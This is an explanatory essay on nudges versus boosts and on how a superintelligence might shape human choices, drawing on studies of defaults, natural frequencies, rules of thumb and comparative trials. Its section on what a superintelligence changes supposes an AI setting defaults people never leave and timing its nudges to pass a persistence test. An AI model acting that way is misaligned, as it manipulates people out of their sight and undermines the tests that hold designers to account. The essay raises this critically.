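# Boosting people's competence versus nudging them: how a superintelligence might influence human choices

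## What are nudges and boosts, and why does the difference matter for a superintelligence?

Nudging and boosting are two ways of influencing people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing what the options cost. A nudge alters the setting in which someone chooses, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level or an employer enrols new staff in the pension plan but lets them leave. A boost teaches the person something, such as how to work out what a positive medical test means. Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, named the first approach and made it popular with governments. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) set out the second as an alternative. Both pairs were writing about nudges and boosts designed by humans. The distinction matters in a different way if the designer is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human thinking in practically every field.

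A superintelligence might never forbid anyone anything. But if people relied on it for information and let it handle their affairs, it would still decide what they saw first, what happened if they did nothing, and how the facts were worded. All three already influence people's choices. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, notes that television viewers are more likely to pick a station numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2015), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, compare two American pension plans with different defaults, the options that take effect if a person does not act. One plan enrolled people at a contribution of 3 percent of pay, and 28 percent of employees ended up at that rate. The other enrolled them at 6 percent, and 49 percent ended up there. Wording matters about as much. In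 a study cited in the same paper, 80 percent of respondents said they would probably take a cancer test that cut their risk of dying from the disease "by around one third". When the researchers described the same benefit as a fall from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, 53 percent said so.

Thaler and Sunstein call the setting in which people choose, including its defaults, order, wording and layout, "choice architecture", and they argue that it is unavoidable. Their example is an invented school official, Carolyn, who discovers that moving the food around in her cafeterias changes what children eat. She could place the food at random, but then pupils at some schools would eat worse than pupils at others. She could try to reproduce what the children would pick on their own, but what they pick depends on where the food is, so there is no independent choice for her to copy. Sunstein extends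 the point to the state, whose contract law, websites and schools all influence people whether or not any official intends it.

Influence is therefore unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that steering is, if steering means selecting an influence because of the particular choices it will produce. Thaler and Sunstein give the example of an employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of monthly. The staff may save more because they get a third pay cheque in two months of the year, but the employer may not have had this in mind. We can therefore ask both what kind of influence a designer uses and what it selects that influence for.

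### Two ways to raise retirement savings

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior in a ..." without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, whereas a ban on junk food removes an option. Nudges are meant to make people better off, as judged by themselves, an approach Thaler and Sunstein call libertarian paternalism.

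Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff write that boosts "target competences rather than immediate behavior". A competence here is a skill, strategy or habit of self-control that a person can use at will. The definition also requires that the person can see the boost's aim and is free to decline it.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff illustrate the contrast between nudges and boosts with retirement saving, where many people fail to do what they say they want. In a 2001 survey at a large US employer, described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, 68 percent of employees felt they were saving too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent followed through.

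Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save More Tomorrow*, tested a nudge for people in this position. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains the steps in its own *Save More Tomorrow*. About three months before a scheduled pay rise, the employer asks employees whether they would like to commit to saving more later. For those who join, the contribution goes up with the first pay cheque after the rise and again with later rises, and they stay in until they opt out.

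The plan turns three familiar weaknesses to the saver's advantage. The first is present bias, a strong preference for rewards now over rewards later, which fades when both rewards are some way off. Many people would take one apple today over two next week, but two apples next week over one in three days. The plan therefore asks people to agree now to save more later. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains. Because the extra saving comes out of a pay rise, take-home pay need never fall, so members have little loss to feel. The third is inertia, which helps because a member who does nothing saves more each year. In the first company to try the plan, Thaler and Benartzi found that 78 percent of those offered it joined, and 80 percent of the joiners were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Over 40 months, the members' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to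 13.6 percent.

No equivalent boost existed, so Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketched one from two parts that researchers had tried separately. The first part is teaching rules of thumb instead of financial theory. It is modeled on a training scheme for small-business owners in the Dominican Republic, which left out double-entry accounting and told people to keep business and household money in two drawers, with a written IOU for any money moved between them. Owners could then work out their monthly profit by counting what was in the business drawer. A similar savings course would skip compound interest and risk diversification and teach something like the 1/N rule, which is to divide the money equally among the N funds available.

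The second part strengthens a person's sense of connection to their future self. In one set of experiments, participants interacted with digitally aged images of themselves and were then more willing to choose a later sum of money over an immediate one. Showing someone such an image just before a decision is close to nudging. The technique becomes a boost when the person can bring their future self to mind without help, whenever they choose.

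Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff do not claim that their boost would raise savings more than the plan does, and nobody could know without a trial. The contrast is also a little less clear than they suggest. They list automatic enrolment among the plan's features, but in the original version employees had to choose to join, and only the later increases were automatic. A consultant first offered them advice based on their stated preferences, then suggested the plan to those who were reluctant to take that advice. The plan's aim was visible and participation was voluntary, which are two features of a boost. But although members' savings grew, they did not get any better at planning, and the plan did not require them to.

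### Two views of the mind

Nudging and boosting come from two research traditions that disagree about how capable people are. Both traditions start from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, the observation that people decide with limited time, information and computing power.

Heuristics-and-biases research, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s, catalogues the errors that result. A heuristic is a simple rule for deciding that ignores some of the available information. In this tradition, heuristics save effort but lead to predictable mistakes. Kahneman and others explain these mistakes by distinguishing two systems of thinking, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Thaler and Sunstein illustrate the mistakes with a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first answer that the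 ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, which anyone can confirm by checking, but people often don't check. If even experts make such errors and training does little to correct them, it makes sense to change the setting in which people choose instead of trying to change how they think.

Simple-heuristics research, which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, examines the environments in which simple rules do well. They often do. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, review studies from business, medicine and law in which simple rules predicted as accurately as complex methods or more so. This is partly because a complex model fitted to a small sample picks up the accidents of that sample along with the pattern, and then predicts new cases badly. A rule that ignores most of the data is less prone to this error. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig describe a screening tool for depressed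 mood that uses at most four yes-or-no questions and stops at the first no. It detected depressed mood as well as two statistical models that used, on average, almost five times as many pieces of information.

The two traditions have partly been measuring different things. Herzog and Hertwig point out that psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s let people practise a task repeatedly with feedback, and concluded that people were decent intuitive statisticians. The heuristics-and-biases experiments mostly used short written scenarios with little feedback and no practice. They are good evidence about how people first respond, but weaker evidence about what people can learn to do, which is what matters for boosting. (Hertwig contributed to the simple-heuristics programme, an interest that he and Grüne-Yanoff disclose.) Boosting doesn't require the more optimistic view to be entirely right, only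 that training can improve how people decide, which is compatible with their having many biases.

Thaler and Sunstein think defaults nudge people largely through inertia, but simple-heuristics researchers think people often take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. If the simple-heuristics researchers are right, defaults should have more influence when their designer has a stronger reputation for knowing best. A superintelligence would presumably have a very good reputation, so its defaults should be especially influential.

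Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges from boosts on seven dimensions, which they admit are not all independent. Herzog and Hertwig keep the same seven.

| Dimension | Nudge (non-educative) | Boost (long-term) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Behaviour | Competence |
| Research behind it | Studies of systematic error | Studies of what people do well and how to build on it |
| How it works | Uses weaknesses of thought and motivation, together with a changed choice architecture | Changes skills, knowledge, decision tools or the environment |
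| View of the mind | Two systems, automatic and deliberate | Mental processes that training can change |
| Reversibility | Behaviour reverts when the nudge goes | Effects should outlast the intervention |
| Ambition | Repair of serious mistakes in particular settings | Skills for one field or for many |
| Ethics | May violate autonomy and transparency | Has to be transparent, and the person can refuse |

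The column headings are qualified because the table compares the two ends of a range. In the middle are educative nudges, such as warnings, labels and reminders, which work by informing people. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these largely overlap with what they call short-term boosts, which improve a decision in one context only. A doctor who tells a patient that 8 of every 17 people with these symptoms have the disease, instead of giving three conditional probabilities, has helped only with that decision. Teaching the patient to convert such probabilities into counts is a long-term boost.

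Sunstein objects that critics define nudges too narrowly, since many nudges exploit no bias. His favourite example is a GPS, which tells drivers how to reach a destination they have picked and imposes no penalty if they ignore it. This is a fair reply to the charge that nudges exploit people's weaknesses. But a driver can follow a GPS for years without learning the city, and an AI adviser could likewise serve people faithfully without making them more competent.

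### What a superintelligence changes

Human designers nudge crudely, setting one default for a whole workforce and hoping it suits most people. Herzog and Hertwig therefore advise against nudging when people's goals are uncertain or differ widely. They also advise against it when the designer may not be benevolent or when the nudge works only if people don't notice it. A superintelligence could predict how each person would respond, and perhaps what each person wanted, and tailor its influence to fit. That would weaken the worries about uncertain or differing goals, but not those about the designer's motives or influence that depends on going unnoticed.

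Prediction on that scale also raises a problem for the definition of a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein call freedom to choose "the best safeguard against bad choice architecture", but it only works if enough people use it when a design serves them badly. A designer that knew which settings each person would opt out of could give everyone a setting they would never leave. Every option would remain open and easy to choose, so the arrangement would still count as nudging. Unlike the employer with the fortnightly payroll, such a designer could not easily say that it had not foreseen the effect.

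A superintelligence could also tutor everyone individually at almost no cost to itself. Cost has been one of the main practical arguments for nudges, since a government can change a default for millions of people at once. Boosts take time and effort from both teacher and learner, although Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2019), in *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions*, note that some need only minutes and others a few hours. With a superintelligence as tutor, the learner's time and motivation would still be scarce, but the designer could no longer justify choosing a nudge because teaching is too expensive.

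A superintelligence could also weaken one argument for boosts. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff want people to have skills they can use anywhere because no policymaker controls how drug companies, doctors and advertisers present the facts. An AI through which people got most of their information could correct the presentation everywhere at once. If cost and reach are no longer constraints, the choice between nudging and boosting depends mainly on how much power each would leave the designer. Anyone with power over which choices people end up making governs them, even if no option is off limits.

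One view is that a superintelligence that boosted people would not be governing them. A nudge steers people toward the choice its designer has in mind, whereas a person who has learned to read risks or resist an impulse can use that skill for ends the teacher never considered, and to question the teacher's own advice.

The other answer is that boosting still governs people but hides this in the curriculum, where the designer chooses the skills, the examples, the order of teaching and the standard of success. The 1/N rule shows how this could happen. It is a real skill that is easy to learn, and savers are free to ignore it. Those who use it will feel, with some justification, that the decision was their own. But the rule splits money equally among the funds listed, so the result depends on the list. If the list has four share funds and one bond fund, the saver puts 80 percent into shares.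 If it has one share fund and four bond funds, the saver puts in 20 percent.

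## How does a boost change the way a person decides?

When savers use the 1/N rule to divide their money equally among the funds on offer, the result depends on which funds are listed. Savers who understand this can count the share funds before splitting their money, while those who have only memorised the rule have no reason to look. Boosts differ in how much of this understanding they give people. One of the best-studied boosts teaches people to interpret a medical test, and the arithmetic explains much of why it works.

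### One test result, worked out twice

Suppose 1 percent of people have a certain disease. A test detects it in 90 percent of the people who have it, and also comes back positive for 9 percent of the people who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

A common answer is about 90 percent. But 90 percent is the chance that an ill person tests positive, and the patient wants to know the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, connects the two (the vertical bar means "given"):

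P(ill | positive) = P(ill) × P(positive | ill) ÷ [P(ill) × P(positive | ill) + P(healthy) × P(positive | healthy)]

With the numbers filled in, this becomes:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The person has about a 9 percent chance of being ill. Now take the same facts and imagine 1,000 people taking the test.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
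| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | about 89 | about 901 | 990 |

About 98 people test positive, and 9 of them are ill. Nine out of 98 is again about 9 percent.

Counts like these are called natural frequencies. A doctor would have them after seeing 1,000 patients and keeping a tally, without adjusting the numbers to make the ill and healthy groups the same size. The statement "90 of every 100 ill people test positive, and 9 of every 100 healthy people do" also gives frequencies, but it treats the two groups as the same size and so leaves out that healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1. A reader who divides 90 by 99 gets 91 percent, about ten times the right answer.

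The natural version is easier because its counts already include the base rate, the share of people who have the disease to begin with. The 90 percent and the 9 percent are shares of two groups of very different sizes, so readers can't compare them directly. The 9 and the 89 are both counts of people who test positive, so readers can see that most of these people are healthy. To find the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, they only need to divide 9 by the sum of 9 and 89.

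Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition concluded in the 1970s and 1980s that people systematically neglect base rates. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe later experiments that gave students, patients, doctors and lawyers the same kind of problem stated in natural frequencies. All four groups reasoned better without any teaching. Some psychologists suggest this is because the mind evolved to work with tallies of events. The case for the boost doesn't depend on this explanation, since the simpler arithmetic would be reason enough to expect an improvement.

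### Giving people the counts, or teaching them to make their own

Printing "9 of 98" on a clinic's leaflet is a short-term boost, while teaching patients to make the conversion themselves is a long-term one. The long-term boost still works when the facts change. Suppose a specialist clinic gives the same test to patients with symptoms of the disease, 10 percent of whom have it. Of 1,000 such patients, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 81 of the 900 who are healthy. A positive result now means a 53 percent chance of illness (90 out of 171). A patient who relies on the leaflet will badly underestimate that chance, but one who has learned the method can work it out from the new 10 percent rate.

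Herzog and Hertwig lay out the method as a tree. The learner pictures a round number of people and uses the base rate to divide them into ill and healthy. They then divide each group by test result, pick out everyone who tested positive, and work out what share of them are ill. The learner still does the multiplication that Bayes' rule requires, but in steps that each produce a number of people, so a mistake is easier to spot.

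Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, used a computerised tutorial to teach some participants to build frequency representations and a comparison group to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. They tested both groups immediately, on new types of problem, and again some weeks later. Both groups applied what they had learned to new problems about equally well, but the frequency group gained more at first and kept more of that gain. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that the frequency skill had not declined after 15 weeks.

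Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, found something similar with 113 students, who learned either Bayes' rule or one of three ways of laying out the problem (two-by-two tables, frequency grids or frequency trees). All the groups did equally well straight after the lesson, but four weeks later those who had learned the formula solved fewer problems than the others. The two studies differ on whether frequencies are easier to learn at first, but in both, the skill lasted longer when it was taught with frequencies. This is probably because a person who forgets part of a formula can't rebuild it, while a person who remembers to imagine 1,000 people can work out the rest.

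The results are limited because the participants were students and the problems they were given included every number they needed. A real patient often has to find out the base rate or the false-positive rate first, and may not know to ask.

Short-term boosts are still valuable, because many people will never take a course. In 1995 a British medicines committee announced that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. If the committee had given those figures, women could have seen without training how small the increase was. But they depended on the committee to choose the better wording, and a woman who had learned to ask "twice how many?" would have depended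 on it less.

Even a boost that only clarifies the facts can move people's choices in a predictable direction. In an experiment by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, German students divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a description of the expected return. Others used a simulator that drew possible returns one at a time from historical data and gradually built up the whole distribution. The students with the simulator remembered the expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately, and put more money into the risky fund. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think this could help in Germany, where many people distrust shares. They may be right, but a designer who chose the simulator to get people to invest more in shares would be steering their choices.

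### Rules that people can explain

Unlike the medical test, most decisions don't come with known probabilities, so a boost for them will often teach a heuristic instead. A heuristic is transparent to the person using it if they can state the rule, see why it works, and know where it fails.

The fast-and-frugal decision tree is one kind that lends itself to this. It is a short series of questions, each offering a chance to stop and decide, as in the screening tool for depressed mood. Aikman and colleagues (2021) built one to identify banks at risk of failing, using statistical analysis and the knowledge of Bank of England experts. The first question is whether the bank's leverage ratio, its own capital as a share of its assets, is below 4.1 percent. If it is, the bank gets a red flag at once. If not, up to three more questions follow, about the bank's market-based capital ratio, its wholesale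 funding and its loans relative to its deposits.

A regulator can state this rule from memory and see the reason for it. If a bank's capital is 4 percent of its assets, a 4 percent fall in the value of those assets wipes out the capital. A statistical model with many weighted terms might flag the same bank, but the regulator would find it much harder to explain why.

According to Herzog and Hertwig, the tree flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis and cleared 50 percent of those that survived, which was about as good as a more complex regression model. To put this in natural frequencies, suppose that 10 of every 100 banks are going to fail. The tree would flag about 8 of them, along with 45 of the 90 sound banks, so only about 15 percent of the flagged banks would fail. The tree is therefore reasonable for deciding which banks to inspect but poor for deciding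 which to close. It could also become less accurate if the next crisis had different causes, or if banks learned the cut-offs and arranged their accounts to stay just above them.

A few questions can match a complex model partly because complex models have trouble with small samples. Herzog and Hertwig also point out that many problems have a large number of different models with similar accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers have used machine learning to search for such rules. One search produced a six-item checklist for predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Its error rate was 34 percent, compared with 33 and 37 percent for two more complex models.

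The two-drawer rule for small businesses is even simpler. It works because money from sales goes into the business drawer and money for expenses comes out, so what remains gives a rough idea of profit. The rule fails when cash and profit differ. An owner who has just bought two months' stock will have less in the drawer than the profit would suggest, and one who hasn't yet paid a supplier will have more.

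Drexler, Fischer and Schoar (2014), in *Keeping It Simple*, tested a course built around this rule with 1,193 clients of a bank in the Dominican Republic. Ninety percent of them were women, and most ran very small businesses such as shops and beauty salons. The researchers randomly assigned them to the rule-of-thumb course, a standard accounting course or no course. Both courses met once a week for three hours, the rule-of-thumb course for five weeks and the accounting course for six. At least a year after the training, the researchers surveyed the owners again. The table gives the share of untrained owners who followed each practice and the difference, in percentage points, that each course made.

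| Practice | No course | Accounting course | Rule-of-thumb course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps business and personal cash apart | 71% | 0 | +8 |
| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 |
| Keeps separate business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 | +12 |
| Sets cash aside for business expenses | 48% | +7 | +12 |
| Calculates revenues formally | 72% | +2 | +6 |

All five gains from the rule-of-thumb course were statistically significant. For the accounting course, only the gain in setting cash aside was.

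Owners might have told the surveyors what the course had taught them to say, so the researchers also looked for contradictions in the owners' figures, such as higher sales in a bad week than in an average one. Half of the untrained owners made at least one such error, and the rule-of-thumb course cut that share by 9 percentage points. This is better evidence that the owners had started keeping track of their money.

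The evidence on sales is weaker. Owners who took the rule-of-thumb course reported higher sales in bad weeks, but they decided for themselves which weeks counted as bad, and the result is significant only with an adjustment for earlier sales. Part of any gain may also have been sales taken from neighbours, since sales fell slightly at businesses near many trained owners in the same trade.

The rule-of-thumb course did clearly better than conventional accounting training among the quarter of owners whose business practices were worst at the start. Across the whole sample, the difference between the courses on a combined index of business practices could easily have been chance, so Herzog and Hertwig overstate the result when they write that the rule-of-thumb course had a substantially greater effect. Drexler and colleagues also sent trainers to visit half of the people assigned to each course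 and review the material with them. The visits brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the simplicity of the rules helped, rather than extra practice.

*Less is More* (Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero, 2019) reports a later trial in Ecuador that supports the general idea. A single four-hour session on rules of thumb raised sales by 7.3 percent and profits by 8.2 percent compared with no training, while a traditional course had no significant effect on either. The effects were larger for owners who did poorly on a test of short-term memory, as expected if simple rules help by demanding less attention. But the programme also used visual cues and a voluntary challenge, in which bank officers checked for 30 days whether owners were following the rules. The cues and checks resemble nudges, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the rules alone.

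### Boosting motivation

People can know what they want to do and still not do it. Motivational boosts teach them ways to follow through. In one of these, mental contrasting with implementation intentions, people picture a goal, identify what is likely to get in the way, and make an if-then plan for dealing with it. A pupil who wants to finish her homework but keeps reaching for her phone might decide, "If I pick up my phone, I will put it in the hall."

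Like many nudges, the plan relies on an automatic reaction, but the pupil chooses both the cue and the response and can use the technique for any other goal. Schunk and colleagues (2022) gave schoolchildren a short training of this kind. Herzog and Hertwig report that it improved the children's self-regulation and academic skills, including reading, and narrowed the gap between richer and poorer children in enrolment in higher education. Other motivational boosts teach people to rearrange their own surroundings, which is known as self-nudging.

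### What remains when the intervention stops

Many programmes mix teaching with prompts, so it isn't always obvious which of the two has worked. To find out, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest removing an intervention that has been changing behaviour while keeping everything else the same. The intervention was probably a nudge if people go back to what they did before, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour persists. This should work because a nudge changes only the surroundings, while a boost leaves people with a skill they keep after the teaching ends.

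This test works well for simple cases, though others are harder to judge. If people stop eating fruit when a canteen moves it back to the bottom shelf, they had been eating it because of where it was placed. The two-drawer rule passes the test, since owners were still following it a year after their last class.

A nudge can form a habit. If the fruit stays at eye level for three years, some people may go on choosing it after it moves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff recognise this possibility and say that the nudge has then become a boost. That is hard to reconcile with their own definition, which requires that people can see the aim and are free to decline. The diners never agreed to acquire the habit and may not know that they have it. Drivers, by contrast, can learn to open the car door with the far hand, so that their body turns and they see any approaching cyclist. They may need a reminder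 on the door handle at first, but they know what the habit is for and chose to learn it. Both habits can last after the prompt is removed, so that test doesn't distinguish them. A superintelligence might be able to predict which of its nudges would become habits. It could then withdraw them and pass the test, although people had learned nothing they could explain or use elsewhere.

Behaviour can also persist through inertia after a nudge is removed. If a company stops automatically enrolling new staff in its pension plan, an employee it had already enrolled that way will probably keep contributing, but only because leaving the plan would take some effort.

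The opposite problem arises when a skill fades. The students in Ruscio's study who learned Bayes' rule could use it straight after the lesson but had lost some of that ability four weeks later. It makes more sense to call the lesson a boost that didn't fully last, because it taught them a method openly and did nothing to their surroundings, even though it looks partly like a nudge if judged by persistence alone. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff allow for this by saying that the effects of a successful boost should persist. Testing for persistence then shows how well a boost has worked, and we need to look at the intervention itself to decide whether it was a boost.

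Lasting effects don't require a lasting skill either. Herzog and Hertwig describe a trial in which some chronic pain patients learned about the harms of opioids from a simulation and others from a table of facts. Nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. They understood one drug's risks better, which was enough to change an important decision, but the simulation hadn't taught them how to assess other drugs.

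Finally, a boost can succeed without changing behaviour. A woman who learns to interpret a screening test may conclude that she was right to have it, and go on having it. A researcher who looked only at her behaviour would find no effect.

A better test would remove the help and also change the problem, so that the old answer would be wrong. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer did part of this by giving people new problems. Someone who has learned to convert percentages into counts can work out that a positive result at the specialist clinic means a 53 percent chance of illness, whereas someone who has only memorised the leaflet will still say 9 percent.

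## How do boosts and nudges compare in trials?

Researchers have tested nudges and boosts on the same decision only a few times, and neither approach has consistently worked better. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers defined success, and success is harder to define for a boost than for a nudge.

### Gambles and flood insurance

In *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri (2019) gave 1,009 Americans eight choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble. One choice was between $200 for sure and a 25 percent chance of $910. The researchers counted the gamble as the better option because its expected value, the payoff multiplied by its probability, was higher (0.25 × $910 = $227.50).

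Some participants got a disclosure nudge, which showed them the expected values already worked out. Others got a social nudge, a message that the better option was also the most popular. The boost group learned how to calculate expected values and had to solve three practice problems before continuing. A control group got no help.

The boost improved choices about gains the most, while the disclosure nudge improved choices about losses the most. The researchers then repeated the study with 414 people in Serbia and added two choices for small amounts of real money. In the choice about a gain, 46 percent of the boost group chose the better option, compared with 28 percent of the control group, 25 percent of the social nudge group and 24 percent of the disclosure group. In the choice about a loss, between 73 and 81 percent of each group chose the better option. Each result comes from a single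 question, and the statistical analysis left some doubt about whether even the larger difference was reliable.

The test also suited the boost unusually well, because the researchers scored the boost group on the skill it had just learned, picking the option with the higher expected value. They counted taking a certain $200 as a mistake, even though someone who needs the money may have good reason to take it.

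Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, used a test that suited nudges. He asked 320 people recruited online to imagine owning a coastal house with a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would cause $75,000 of damage. The expected loss is $750 a year, or $62.50 a month. Participants stated the most they would pay each month for full cover.

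One nudge restated the risk as a 26 percent chance of a flood over 30 years. A second nudge added photographs of floods and facts about recent hurricanes. The boost was a short lesson on reading probabilities as frequencies, followed by a description of the risk as "1 in 100".

| Group | Willing to consider insurance | Average offer per month, everyone | Average offer, those willing |
|---|---|---|---|
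| No intervention | 89% | $58.30 | $65.39 |
| Boost | 81% | $49.63 | $60.97 |
| 30-year nudge | 89% | $61.15 | $68.68 |
| 30-year nudge with photographs | 99% | $71.46 | $72.51 |

People who saw the photographs offered about $22 a month more than the boost group, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The boost group offered less than the control group, though the evidence for this is weaker. Bradt concludes that nudges are the more effective policy here, which is correct if the aim is to get more people to buy insurance.

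It is less clear which group made better decisions. The 30-year nudge group's average offer was closest to the expected loss, while the average was about $9 too high with the photographs and about $13 too low with the boost. Among those willing to buy insurance, however, the boost group came closest. The expected loss also isn't the right price for everyone, because a family that a $75,000 repair bill would ruin could sensibly pay more, and one with large savings could go without.

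Most comparisons of nudges and boosts are difficult because the two can succeed in different ways. A nudge has a target behaviour, so researchers can count how many people do it. A boost may succeed by leading people to decline that behaviour, which the count would record as a failure. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to ask whether people understood the decision and whether their choice fitted their own goals. That takes more work than counting, and people are often unsure what their goals are.

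### Electricity use in student housing

Saving electricity is an easier case because a meter measures use and most people who volunteer for an energy trial want to use less. Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues randomly assigned 140 student homes in Stockholm to a nudge, a boost or neither, and followed them for 24 weeks (*A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation*, 2026).

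The nudge was a weekly chart comparing each home's electricity use with the average and with the most efficient homes, along with a smiling or frowning face. The boost group saw their own use without the comparison. They also received stickers for places such as the stove, fridge and shower, each with a code they could scan for a new energy-saving tip every week.

The trial began at the start of winter, and electricity use rose in the homes that got neither treatment. Compared with those homes, the nudge saved 2.0 kWh a week and the boost saved 1.9 kWh, or roughly 9 percent of what a typical home used before the trial. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

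Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the boost did not save more energy than the nudge, and it did not gain a lead as people learned more tips. By the last six weeks of the analysis, neither treatment had a statistically significant effect. Scanning peaked about two and a half months in and then fell to less than one scan a week. The boost group did slightly better than the control group on a quiz about saving energy, but the difference was borderline. Because people gained so little competence, the trial is a weak test of what competence can do.

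In an earlier trial by two of the same researchers, students in the boost group used 27 percent less electricity over 29 weeks than those in the nudge group. But that trial had only 65 participants and no meter readings from before it began, so the groups may have differed from the start. Neither group differed reliably from a third group that only received information. The newer trial was larger and had such readings, so its finding of no difference deserves more weight.

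*Improving hand hygiene in hospitals* (2021) provides some evidence on what happens after an intervention ends. In a Dutch hospital, one ward received a reworded message, another received a lesson about infection risk, and a third carried on as usual. Nurses cleaned their hands more often with either intervention, and the effect of the lesson held for a week after it was withdrawn. A week is short, though, and with only one ward per treatment, the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the lesson from other differences between the wards.

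### The wider record

Far more studies have tested nudges or boosts separately than have compared them directly. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found that nudging had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average nudged person would do more of the target behaviour than about 67 percent of people who weren't nudged.

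That figure is probably much too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a correction for this publication bias and put the average at 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero. On that estimate, the average nudged person would do more than about 52 percent of people who were not nudged. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a later review of 14 meta-analyses that also found a small positive average effect, which could not be distinguished from zero after correction.

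Government trials suffer less from this problem, since a nudge unit can keep a record of everything it tries. DellaVigna and Linos compared trials published in academic journals with trials run by two large nudge units in the United States. The published nudges raised take-up of the target behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and the nudge units' by 1.4 points. Selective publication explains most of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to forecast the nudge units' results. Most guessed too high, but nudge practitioners were almost exactly right. An increase of 1.4 points is small, but it can be worthwhile when the nudge is a reworded letter to a million people.

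Trials can overstate a nudge's effect even when the effect is real. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) draws on 123 trials with more than 20 million people to explain why promising nudges often have smaller effects than expected when governments or firms expand them. One reason is that people differ in how motivated they already are. Another is substitution. If a text message brings someone to a clinic for a flu vaccine they would otherwise have had at a pharmacy, the clinic records a success but no extra person is vaccinated.

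Boosts have been tested less than nudges, and much of the evidence comes from financial education. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014) found that financial education explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in people's financial behaviour. The effects were weaker in low-income groups, and even courses with many hours of teaching had almost no effect after 20 months. Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022) reached a more positive conclusion from 76 randomised trials. They found average gains of about 0.2 standard deviations in knowledge and 0.1 in behaviour, and did not find the rapid fading that the earlier review had reported.

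The gap between that 0.1 and the 0.04 for nudges is not good evidence that boosts work better, because the studies measured different behaviours in different people and the corrections for bias are uncertain. Conventional financial education is also an imperfect stand-in for boosting, since many courses teach concepts such as compound interest instead of simple rules that people can apply straight away.

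*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covers nudges, boosts and financial incentives together, using 269 meta-analyses of more than 6,000 randomised trials. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, but the effects varied widely. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten are below zero and about one in seven is above 0.2. Knowing that an intervention is a nudge or a boost therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it will work.

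How long effects last also varies within each approach. The skill of turning probabilities into counts and the two-drawer rule for small businesses both lasted, but the savings in Stockholm faded within months. Some nudges last too. Reports from American energy companies comparing households with their neighbours have persistently reduced energy use.

### Hertwig's six rules

Neither approach is better everywhere, so it makes more sense to ask when each is likely to work. *When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) offers policymakers six rules.

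| Situation | Hertwig's advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People lack the ability or motivation to learn the skill | Nudge | A patient who struggles with basic arithmetic may not benefit from a lesson on test results |
| 2. People's goals are unknown, varied or in conflict | Boost | A parent wants to save both for retirement and for a child's education |
| 3. The nudge works only if people don't notice it | Boost | Diners might resist a menu if they knew that its order was meant to influence them |
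| 4. The government may not be benevolent, or it lets firms design harmful choice settings | Boost | A drug company describes benefits as relative risks, which sound large, and harms as absolute risks, which sound small |
| 5. The aim is behaviour that lasts and carries over to other settings | Boost, other things being equal | A redesigned school canteen has no control over the snacks sold on the way home |
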